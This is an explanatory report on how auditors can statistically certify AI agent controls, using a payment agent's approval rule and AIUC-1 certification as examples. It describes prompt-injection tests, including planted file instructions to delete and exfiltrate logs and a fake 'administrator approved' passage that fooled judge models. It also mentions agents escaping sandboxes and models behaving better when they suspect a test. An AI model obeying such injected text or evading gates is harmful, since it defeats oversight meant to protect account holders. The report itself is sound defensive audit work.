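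The weakest point is how closely staged demands resemble real ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state the usual requirement that each case must come up in testing with the same probability as in real operation. Testers can't meet this requirement for attacks that haven't been invented yet. If 5% of real attacks hide their instructions in images and the filter reads only text, the true miss rate is at least 5%. The catastrophe rate could then be five times the certified one, and even a million staged attacks in plain text wouldn't reveal it.

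Testers can favor difficult cases, so the miss rate is probably higher in testing than in real use. This helps only if they judge difficulty correctly. Salako and Zhao note that a long run of successes may mean the supposedly difficult cases were easy for the software.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. This is a serious problem for a rule that exists only in the model's instructions, but much less of one for a permission check in the payment software, which runs the same code on staged and real transfers.

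### Layers that fail together

Suppose a person also has to approve every transfer out of the pooled account, and separate tests show that the filter and the approver each miss at most 1% of staged demands. If their failures are unrelated, multiplying the two rates shows that both miss at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

But perhaps 0.5% of the demands are fake invoices that copy a real supplier's in every detail, and neither the filter nor the approver ever catches them. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of 1%, but together they miss at least 0.5% of demands, fifty times the 0.01% we get by multiplying their miss rates.

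Without knowing how the failures are related, an auditor can claim only that the two layers together miss no more than the better one alone, which here is 1%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies similar limits to a group of judges, any of which can block an action. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a more general result by Bishop and Povyakalo. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and those failures may be related in any way, testing the components separately has no advantage over testing the whole system.

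The remedy is to test both layers at once. About 30,000 staged demands with no joint failure would show a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000. This is feasible with a human approver if the filter stops 99% of the demands, because only about 300 then reach the approver, and reviewing them at a minute each takes five hours. The staged demands have to be mixed in with real requests, because an approver who knows about the test will read more carefully. Even without being told, someone who normally sees no attacks and then sees 300 in a month will probably become more alert, which makes the result too favourable.

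### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

When a catastrophe takes several steps, an evaluator can test each step separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with forty failed tests at four milestones. If each failure erased the agent's progress, these results implied at most a 1% chance that it would complete every step within 169 attempts. If the agent kept its progress after failing, the same 1% limit held for only ten attempts.

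At 97.5% confidence, forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone, so the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. An agent that loses its progress when it fails needs four in a row. Within 169 attempts, such a run can end at any of 166 attempts, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most 166 times the chance of a single run, or just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

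The gap is much larger for stricter claims. To certify that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing within a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none. Real agents can keep progress between runs, for example by saving a stolen password to memory or leaving a changed setting behind. A company that wants to use the smaller number therefore has to show that it wipes everything between attempts, and this wiping is another control that could fail.

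The forty failures come from tests of Gemini 1.0 models that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about any current agent.

Both limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The tests don't check this assumption. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself may have learned something on the way that the evaluator's prepared starting point leaves out. An agent may also find a route that skips a milestone. The researchers cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who reported that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

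They also give an example of a hidden common factor, which can be adapted to the transfer case. Suppose that on 1% of days a fault in the access system lets every attempt succeed, and on all other days every attempt fails. An evaluator who tests each of two milestones on randomly chosen days will find a 1% success rate for both. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts, but the agent actually passes both on 1% of days, because passing the first guarantees that it will pass the second. Even precise measurements of average success rates can't rule out such a factor.

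An evaluator could partly test the assumption on easier tasks, where the agent succeeds often enough to measure its success rate directly. If the product of the milestone rates is far below the measured rate on those tasks, it is probably too low on the dangerous task as well. If the two agree, that is some evidence for the assumption, but the product could still be wrong on the dangerous task.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

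A test that ends safely can still show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this with a request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a particular bad behaviour when it answers the request once. A request that the model refuses 999,999 times in a million has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In most of their experiments, they chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so they didn't have to sample answers until it appeared.

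They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger sets.

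To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For Claude models from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. But some forecasts were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the highest ten.

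The same researchers tried to forecast whether any of a large number of system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model) would make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. When no prompt in the test set had made the model favour the bad answer, their forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a fairly modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18.

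An auditor couldn't use these forecasts as upper bounds. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, and these were too low in about a third of cases. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. They also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in scale. They drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, but real attackers will change their requests when they see what works.

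The probability of an agent's whole trajectory also depends on what the tools return at every step, so a company generally can't calculate it in advance and has to run each request many times. A hundred runs of each of 1,000 requests would cost $100,000 at $1 per run, and a request with a failure probability much below 1% would usually still show no failures. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, they took 100 answers per request, or 500 where fewer than ten requests had produced anything harmful. If an approval rule never fails in any run, the company has no trend to extrapolate.

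This work belongs to a small field called low-probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a small language model would output a particular token on randomly generated text. In importance sampling, the evaluator searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights each one to correct for the search finding such inputs far more often than chance would. In activation extrapolation, the evaluator fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses its tail to estimate the token's probability. Importance sampling worked better, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

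*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines where these methods fail. Parulekar and Liu studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models with one, two or four layers. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated zero, which is as misleading as finding no failures in a sample that is too small. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probability.

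The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the internal states that came closest to producing the token, varies them, keeps the closest again, and so on. A one-in-a-million event can become six steps that each succeed one time in ten. The resulting estimates were less biased than the older method's, but they varied more from token to token, and a few were far too low. When errors in either direction counted about equally, the new method was generally better. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method was better because it tended to estimate too high, so an auditor of a catastrophic failure would have good reason to prefer it.

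All of the evidence above concerns a single token from a tiny model. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates the chance of a harmful full answer to a fixed request. Angell and colleagues steer the model toward unsafe answers and then correct for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than asking the unmodified model repeatedly. An estimate for a full answer is closer to what a company needs, but a trajectory contains many such answers, with tool results in between.

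### Adding what is known in advance

The methods so far treat the control largely as a black box. For a permission check in the payment software, the company also has the code, the results of any formal analysis, and perhaps years of experience with similar checks. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge as a prior, but the auditor must then specify how likely each possible miss rate was before testing.

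In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that people who write down a complete prior usually add assumptions they can't justify. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 and Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have since extended. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the complete prior consistent with that belief that gives the least confidence in the claim.

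An example from Salako and Zhao shows how it works. Before testing, an assessor is 75% confident that a control misses at most 1 demand in 100,000. The claim to support is weaker, that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000. After n demands without a miss, the confidence in the claim is

0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ)

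This reaches 95% after about 20,500 demands. The ordinary zero-failure formula requires 29,956 demands, although its 95% isn't the probability that this control is good. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
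| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. In the last row, the assessor can certify the control without testing it at all. A prior also reduces the testing required for self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports a requirement of 69 million miles, where RAND's calculation gives 275 million. By the formula above, 69 million corresponds to 90% confidence, before any driving, that the cars already cause about a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, an assumption that people who doubt the cars are safe wouldn't accept.

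The method does make the assessor state the belief openly, so others can dispute it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They mainly have in mind simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car, rather than the machine-learning software that drives it. A payment check might have such a record, but a filter built on a model released three months ago hasn't been in use long enough to have one.

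A single failure can make the prior useless. In the example, the 75% might have been the probability that the control never fails. One failure disproves that, and in the worst case only the other 25% remains, so no number of later successes can restore confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting a lower limit on the failure rate, below which no real system can go. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the assessor could still reach 95% confidence after one failure, but would need about 270,000 demands instead of the 20,500 needed with no failures.

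The worst-case prior also depends on the question, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Suppose that after 20,500 clean demands the company asks how likely the next 20,500 are to all be clean. The prior from the example gives 78%, but the worst-case prior for this question, which is equally consistent with the assessor's 75% belief, gives about 76%. The difference is small here, but an assessor who reuses a worst-case prior for a new question can no longer say that the answer is conservative.

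Salako and Zhao found that confidence in the claim can eventually fall as a control keeps passing, if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. If the same assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests are all alike, so a bad control that passes one will pass them all, confidence peaks at about 90% after roughly 35,000 demands without a miss. It then falls to about 43% by 300,000. Even a control with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 should have missed about three demands by then, so a perfect record that long starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the judge overlooked failures.

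If a control is simple enough that it may contain no faults, the confidence levels off rather than falling. An assessor who is 70% sure that a control is perfect, and has the same 5% doubt about the tests, can never be more than about 93% confident. To become more confident, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, for example about how the testers chose their cases.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also give partial credit for evidence gathered before a change in conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, those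 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from about 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds very little.

Their car runs the same software in both seasons, and they leave software changes to later work. Zhao and colleagues do cover new versions, again by starting from a belief about how the new version compares with the old. That belief is hard to justify for an agent that has just received a new model, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the new version is worse.

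A company can also start by seeking approval for a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. Nobody could show in advance that all those flights will be failure-free. But the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer work that formalises this approach for cars as "confidence bootstrapping".

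The company could do the same by letting the agent use the pooled account in 1,000 runs in the first month and 5,000 in the second. That limits how much harm a bad control can do before anyone notices. The company would still rely almost entirely on the prior in the early months, and it would have to repeat at least part of the process for each new model.

### Rules that software can enforce

Strong confidence is easiest to justify when software can enforce a rule exactly. Ray studied which rules a gate can enforce. A gate is a program that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. It can enforce any rule whose violations happen at a definite moment, provided it can establish the relevant facts with certainty and keep track of the relevant history.

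A limit of $10,000 a day on payments to any one recipient meets this condition, because the gate can add up the payments and block any that would exceed the limit. A rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission also meets it. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not, because the gate can't determine at the time of payment whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't take the money back later.

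A company can also write rules that don't do what it intended. Ray proves that in a sufficiently rich rule language, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything. This can always be checked algorithmically in a narrower language that covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions, which is a practical reason to keep the rules for dangerous actions simple.

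A sequence of actions can cause harm even if each action is harmless on its own. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter for such cases. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, such as whether it is in a protected folder, can write files, and has confirmation from the user. From ordinary logs, the method estimates how each kind of tool call changes these facts, with a margin of error. It then works backward from the harmful outcome to find the highest probability that any sequence of permitted calls would reach it within a fixed number of steps. If that probability is above the company's limit, the method forbids calls one at a time until the probability is no longer above the limit.

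The calculation assumes that the agent always makes the worst permitted choice, so the bound applies to any model behind the filter. This is a major advantage over sampling, which has to be repeated for every new version of the model.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. With a limit of 10%, the filter certified a risk of 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. This caution led the filter to forbid about half of the available moves.

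Baheri and Wei then tested their filter in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 runs by a careful scripted agent that never took a harmful route. A simpler method based on the observed frequencies certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an agent designed to do harm then succeeded every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action missing from the logs as if it could have any of its possible outcomes. It blocked 4.2% of situation-action combinations, and the harmful agent never succeeded.

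Next they tested seven agents with and without the filter: the scripted one, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two temperatures each. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained planted instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of an agent's runs ended in harm, depending on the agent, while none of the 1,050 runs with the filter did. The largest model completed its task equally often with and without the filter. The middle one completed it much more often with the filter, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

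By the zero-failure formula, those runs show only that the average rate of harm is below 0.29%. The mathematical bound for this file system was zero to two decimal places, and the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. For the transfer rule, an engineer might record whether an approval exists but forget its amount. The filter would then let an agent obtain approval for $10 and send $10,000, and the certificate would still show no risk. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about user confirmation, a statistical test of the logs detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. They acknowledge that passing this test doesn't show that the list of facts is complete.

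The engineer must also list every possible outcome of each tool call, and every action must go through the filter. The certificate doesn't cover an agent that finds another way to run commands, as some have done in weakened sandboxes.

Many rules depend on a judgement that no simple check can make, such as whether an email contains personal data. For these rules, Ray's gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another model, that scores each action. The company can test the judge on known violations and use the results to set the score above which the gate blocks an action. If real violations resemble the known ones, this threshold guarantees a limit on the share of violations that get through. But the only threshold that meets the limit may be one that blocks every action.

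Ray gave 23 judges the same 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attacks, and set each threshold using half of the attacks. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. The sample size alone explains this, because the guarantee needs at least 19 attacks even with no misses, and half of 35 is 17 or 18. (An ordinary 95% bound would need 59, but Ray's guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the possible sets of attacks.) At a limit of 10%, one judge missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in a million would require about a million known violations.

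The guarantee also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added a short passage to each attack stating that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Finally, Ray ran a complete agent on 949 tasks with and without a gate. The stricter of two gates cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and the attack success rate was 3.2%, a reduction that could be due to chance.

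Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but five succeeded only with it. A company that estimates a gate's effect by counting the attacks in old trajectories that the gate would have blocked will miss attacks like those five.

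## What an attestation can truthfully say

After sampling the transfers, checking the readers and staging some attacks, an auditor still has to describe the results in writing. Most customers will read a paragraph of that description and none of the calculations.

### Attestations, certificates and guarantees

An attestation covers a period that has already ended. According to a comment submitted to California's privacy agency, the CPPA, the AICPA's standards require the accountant who gives the attestation to be independent "in both fact and appearance".

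A certificate records that a company or product met a list of requirements, and usually stays valid for some time afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives a three-year term, with annual surveillance audits, for certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate for an agent could therefore still be valid after the company replaces the model the auditor examined.

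A guarantee is a promise to put things right if something fails. A company that refunds every unapproved transfer gives its customers a guarantee, and it can do that with a poor control as long as it can afford the refunds.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, both certifies agents and sells insurance for them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, argues that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

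Accountants aim for reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor has reasonable assurance that the opinion is right, and the opinion is that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would meet its commitments. One unapproved transfer in a quarter doesn't necessarily contradict either assurance. Accounting standards generally attach no percentage to the phrase, so customers can't convert it into a deviation rate. A company that wants to publish a rate has to state it separately.

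### What a statistical statement has to include

The next table lists what customers need to know to interpret a rate, using the approval rule in the quarter with 20,000 transfers as an example.

| Item | Example | What customers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control and version | Approval rule, three versions | Which model, instructions and settings the result covers |
| Period | April 1 to June 30 | Whether the result covers the latest update |
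| Population and denominator | 20,000 transfers in the ledger | Whether 1% means 200 failures or 2,000 |
| Selection method | One random sample, drawn by the auditor | Whether the company chose the items or tried several samples |
| Tolerable rate | 1%, fixed beforehand | What result would have led the auditor to reject the control |
| Confidence level | 95% | How often the same procedure would pass a bad control |
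| Deviations found | None in 400 | How much evidence there is, and how close the control came to failing |
| Judge accuracy | Readers caught 60 of 60 planted deviations | How many deviations the readers may have missed |
| Exclusions | No unreadable logs; harm from approved transfers not covered | What the auditor left out |

AIUC's list of what an assurance record might identify includes the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, open findings, the accountable owner and the changes that should prompt a reassessment. The owner and the open findings are useful additions to the table. The list has no denominator or confidence level. AIUC separately suggests that companies record their test methods and acceptance criteria, and a tolerable rate would go in that record.

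### A sound statement and a misleading one

An auditor who had done the work in the table could write:

> Between April 1 and June 30, the agent made 20,000 transfers, according to a ledger that we reconciled with the bank. We drew one random sample of 400 and checked whether an authorized person had approved each payee and amount before the money left. We found no unapproved transfers. In a separate test, our reviewers caught all 60 unapproved transfers that we had planted. We conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the quarter's transfers (200) lacked approval, a limit we set before sampling. The approval rule had three versions during the quarter, listed below, and our conclusion concerns their combined result. It does not cover later periods or harm from transfers that a person approved.

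The sample is larger than 299 because the auditor has to allow for deviations the readers miss. Catching 60 of 60 planted deviations shows, at 97.5% confidence, that the readers catch at least 94% of deviations like those. At the same confidence level, 400 clean transfers show that the readers would flag fewer than 0.92% of all transfers. Dividing 0.92% by 0.94 gives an upper bound of 0.98% on the share of transfers that deviate. Each of the two estimates carries a 2.5% risk of error, so this bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

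The company's marketing department might summarise the same audit like this:

> Independent auditors tested our AI agent for a full quarter and found a 0% failure rate, so you can be 95% confident that your money is safe.

The auditors found no failures, but almost everything else in that sentence is wrong. They tested one control, not the whole agent, and read 2% of the transfers. The 0% is the failure rate in the sample, and the quarter as a whole could have had almost 200 unapproved transfers. The 95% isn't the probability that this control is good. "Your money is safe" is a claim about today and about every way of losing money, including a hurried employee approving a thief's request.

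The auditor's full statement is long, and most customers won't finish it. A reasonable short version, with a link to the full one, would be "Auditors checked 400 of 20,000 transfers and found approval for all of them. Up to 1% of the rest could still have lacked it."

### The schemes on offer

AIUC launched publicly on July 23, 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. External auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against the standard, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it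 is certified.

The certificate lasts twelve months. Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, outputs beyond its intended scope, made-up information, unsafe tool calls, vulnerability to attacks and any other risks the company has listed. The tool-call test is the most relevant to the transfer rule. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. A tester tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, any repair and retest, and the remaining risk.

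AIUC's requirements and controls of July 2026 don't specify acceptance criteria such as a tolerable deviation rate, a confidence level or a rule for the number of tests. One optional requirement mentions "sampling outputs for review" without giving a sample size. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* that the auditor and the client decide the details of the tests.

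The standard contains few numbers, and most of them specify how often something must happen. An exception is its advice on which changes need formal approval, which gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as one example. That threshold is far too coarse for an approval rule. If an update raised the rule's failure rate from 0.1% to 5%, its success rate would fall only from 99.9% to 95%, so the change would not need approval on that ground.

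A customer also can't assume that a certified agent has an approval rule. Limits on transaction size are a core control under AIUC-1, but human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental, as are the tamper-evident logs that an auditor's sample would depend on. The standard has 130 controls, 65 of them mandatory, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified voice AI company ElevenLabs.

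In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other, because the SOC 2 auditor tests the company's controls and AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent itself. But the combination also appears to have no published tolerable rate, confidence level or sample-size rule.

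The AICPA has also proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria themselves, which adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). It is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Umesh mentions no numerical limits in the draft. The comment period would be a good time to ask for a rule that any auditor who reports a sampled result must also report the denominator, the number of items and the number of deviations. The AICPA could adopt this rule without choosing one failure rate for every kind of agent.

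### What 5,000 clean prompts show

If an agent never fails on 5,000 independent adversarial prompts, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 0.06% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. This bound is much stricter than in most financial audits, but it applies only to prompts like those tested.

A failure-rate bound from adversarial tests doesn't directly apply to live traffic, which consists mostly of ordinary requests. Suppose a faulty invoice template leads the agent to skip approval on 2% of its normal transfers. A library of attacks wouldn't contain that template, so the agent could pass all 5,000 tests while 400 unapproved transfers went through in a quarter. The bound also doesn't show how often attackers will try something, or whether they will use methods like the testers'.

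The prompts are also unlikely to be independent. Mindgard explains that the figure of more than 5,000 scenarios refers to coverage across categories, not unique techniques, since one attack can appear in many variations. If the 5,000 prompts were 100 attacks in 50 variations each, with a correlation of 0.3 between variations of the same attack, they would be equivalent to about 318 independent prompts, and the upper bound would be about 0.9%. If all the variations of an attack always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 3%.

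ElevenLabs's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if the tests were spread evenly. If the tests were also independent and the agents passed them all, that would be enough to bound the failure rate in each category at about 0.7%. Limebear writes that the standard produces "quantified pass/fail rates" but gives none for ElevenLabs. The upper bound depends heavily on the number of failures. With 50 failures in 5,000 independent prompts, it would be about 1.3%, more than twenty times as high as with none.

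A company can fix the weaknesses that the tests expose and then retake the tests. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 prompts succeed in the first round, the company blocks those 50, and the agent passes all 5,000 in the second round. The 0.06% bound doesn't apply to the second result, because the company knew which prompts to fix. To estimate the repaired agent's failure rate, the testers need new prompts. A report should therefore give the results of both rounds and state whether the second used the same prompts. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for a failed quarterly test, so it is also unclear what happens to the certificate after one.

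### Scope, auditors and incentives

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser has raised objections that sampling more trajectories would not resolve. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which product to submit for certification. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but a definition doesn't stop a vendor from submitting its safest product. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, a practice that would help if every company followed it.

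A platform's certificate can also give a false impression of the agents that customers build on it. ElevenLabs says these customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. That may be a fair way to avoid repeating work, but a customer can still connect the wrong payment tool or set the wrong limit. AIUC itself warns that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

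The vendor chooses its auditor too. Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports have damaged confidence in those reports. For AIUC-1, the vendor can choose among several AIUC-accredited firms.

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

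That reply has some force, because rating agencies didn't insure the bonds they rated, but its strength depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Mindgard reports that a partner insurer pays the claims and that AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how the policies perform. If that is right, AIUC would lose some income in a bad year but wouldn't bear the full losses.

The insurance incentive is also weakest for rare catastrophes. Suppose AIUC's programme covers 20 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic claim. The programme would have no such claim in 82% of years, so overly lenient certification could look profitable for a long time. Failures that nobody notices also produce no claims.

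AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They should also ask how many tests the agent took and how many it failed.

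### A plan for two million trajectories

Suppose the company has grown tenfold, to 2 million trajectories a quarter, 200,000 of which contain a transfer. As before, the agent has had three versions, reading a trajectory takes ten minutes, a reader costs $100 an hour and a staged run costs $1. The company wants an attestation that covers routine failures and gives some evidence about the worst case.

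The auditor starts with the actions for which a single failure would be too many. The ledger shows 1,500 transfers above $50,000, and the access log shows 200 runs that could use the tool for the pooled account. People read all 1,700 trajectories. If they find nothing wrong, the auditor can write:

> Readers examined every transfer above $50,000 and every run with access to the pooled account, 1,700 in all, and found no unapproved payment.

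This sentence needs no confidence level because there was no sampling. It describes only what the readers found. They could have missed something, so their accuracy should appear beside it.

For the roughly 198,500 smaller transfers, the auditor draws a separate random sample of 628 from each version and allows up to two deviations in each. If the true deviation rate is 0.1% throughout, all three versions pass about 92% of the time. If all three do pass, the auditor can write:

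> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of smaller transfers lacked approval under each of the three versions.

The auditor also has to list any deviations. Even if there are none in the sample, nearly 2,000 transfers of up to $50,000 each could be unapproved, so the company should also run a script that matches every transfer to an approval record. The sample is then used mainly to check for problems the script can't detect.

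The approval rule doesn't apply to the other 1.8 million runs, but a different rule does: the agent may give account details only to the account holder. The auditor samples 2,995 of these runs, divided among the versions in proportion to their traffic, and accepts no deviations. (Allowing even one would add about 1,750 trajectories.) A clean sample supports this sentence:

> With 95% confidence, the agent gave account details to the wrong person in fewer than 0.1% of runs without a transfer.

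That could still mean almost 1,800 leaks. If reliable logs show that the agent opened account details in only 600,000 of these runs, the auditor can draw a sample of the same size from those runs and lower the limit to 600 leaks.

For the rare case, testers write 300 different attacks that try to make the agent empty the pooled account. They run each in ten variations against an isolated copy of the current system. Writing takes half an hour per attack. If all 3,000 runs end safely, the auditor should still count only 300 trials, one for each attack. The auditor can then write:

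> No staged attack emptied the pooled account. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of attacks like these would succeed against the version in use on June 30.

The words "like these" are essential because real attackers may invent something the testers didn't. The sentence also includes no quarterly rate because nobody knows how many attacks to expect.

| Part | Trajectories | Hours of work | Cost |
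|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfers and pooled account | 1,700 read | 283 | $28,300 |
| Smaller transfers | 1,884 read | 314 | $31,400 |
| Runs without a transfer | 2,995 read | 499 | $49,900 |
| Staged attacks | 3,000 run | 150 | $18,000 |
| Total | 9,579 | 1,246 | $127,600 |

People read about 0.3% of the quarter's trajectories, and the whole plan costs about 6 cents for each trajectory the agent completed. These figures apply if readers catch every deviation. If they catch only 95%, the two random samples have to grow by about 5%, plus an allowance for uncertainty about the catch rate.

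The 5% risk of error also applies to each of the three statistical sentences separately, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The auditor should say so or use a higher confidence level for each. For example, at a risk of 1.67% per sentence, the required sample of runs without a transfer grows from 2,995 to about 4,100.

The sentences also go out of date at different speeds. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model, new instructions, different permissions or approval thresholds, and new threats. If the company installs a new model on July 1, the sentences about the quarter's transfers and account details remain true, but the sentence about staged attacks describes a system that is no longer in use. Before the new model's release, testers can run 3,000 staged attacks on it for $3,000 plus the cost of writing new attacks, but an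 auditor can't sample its live transfers until it has made some.
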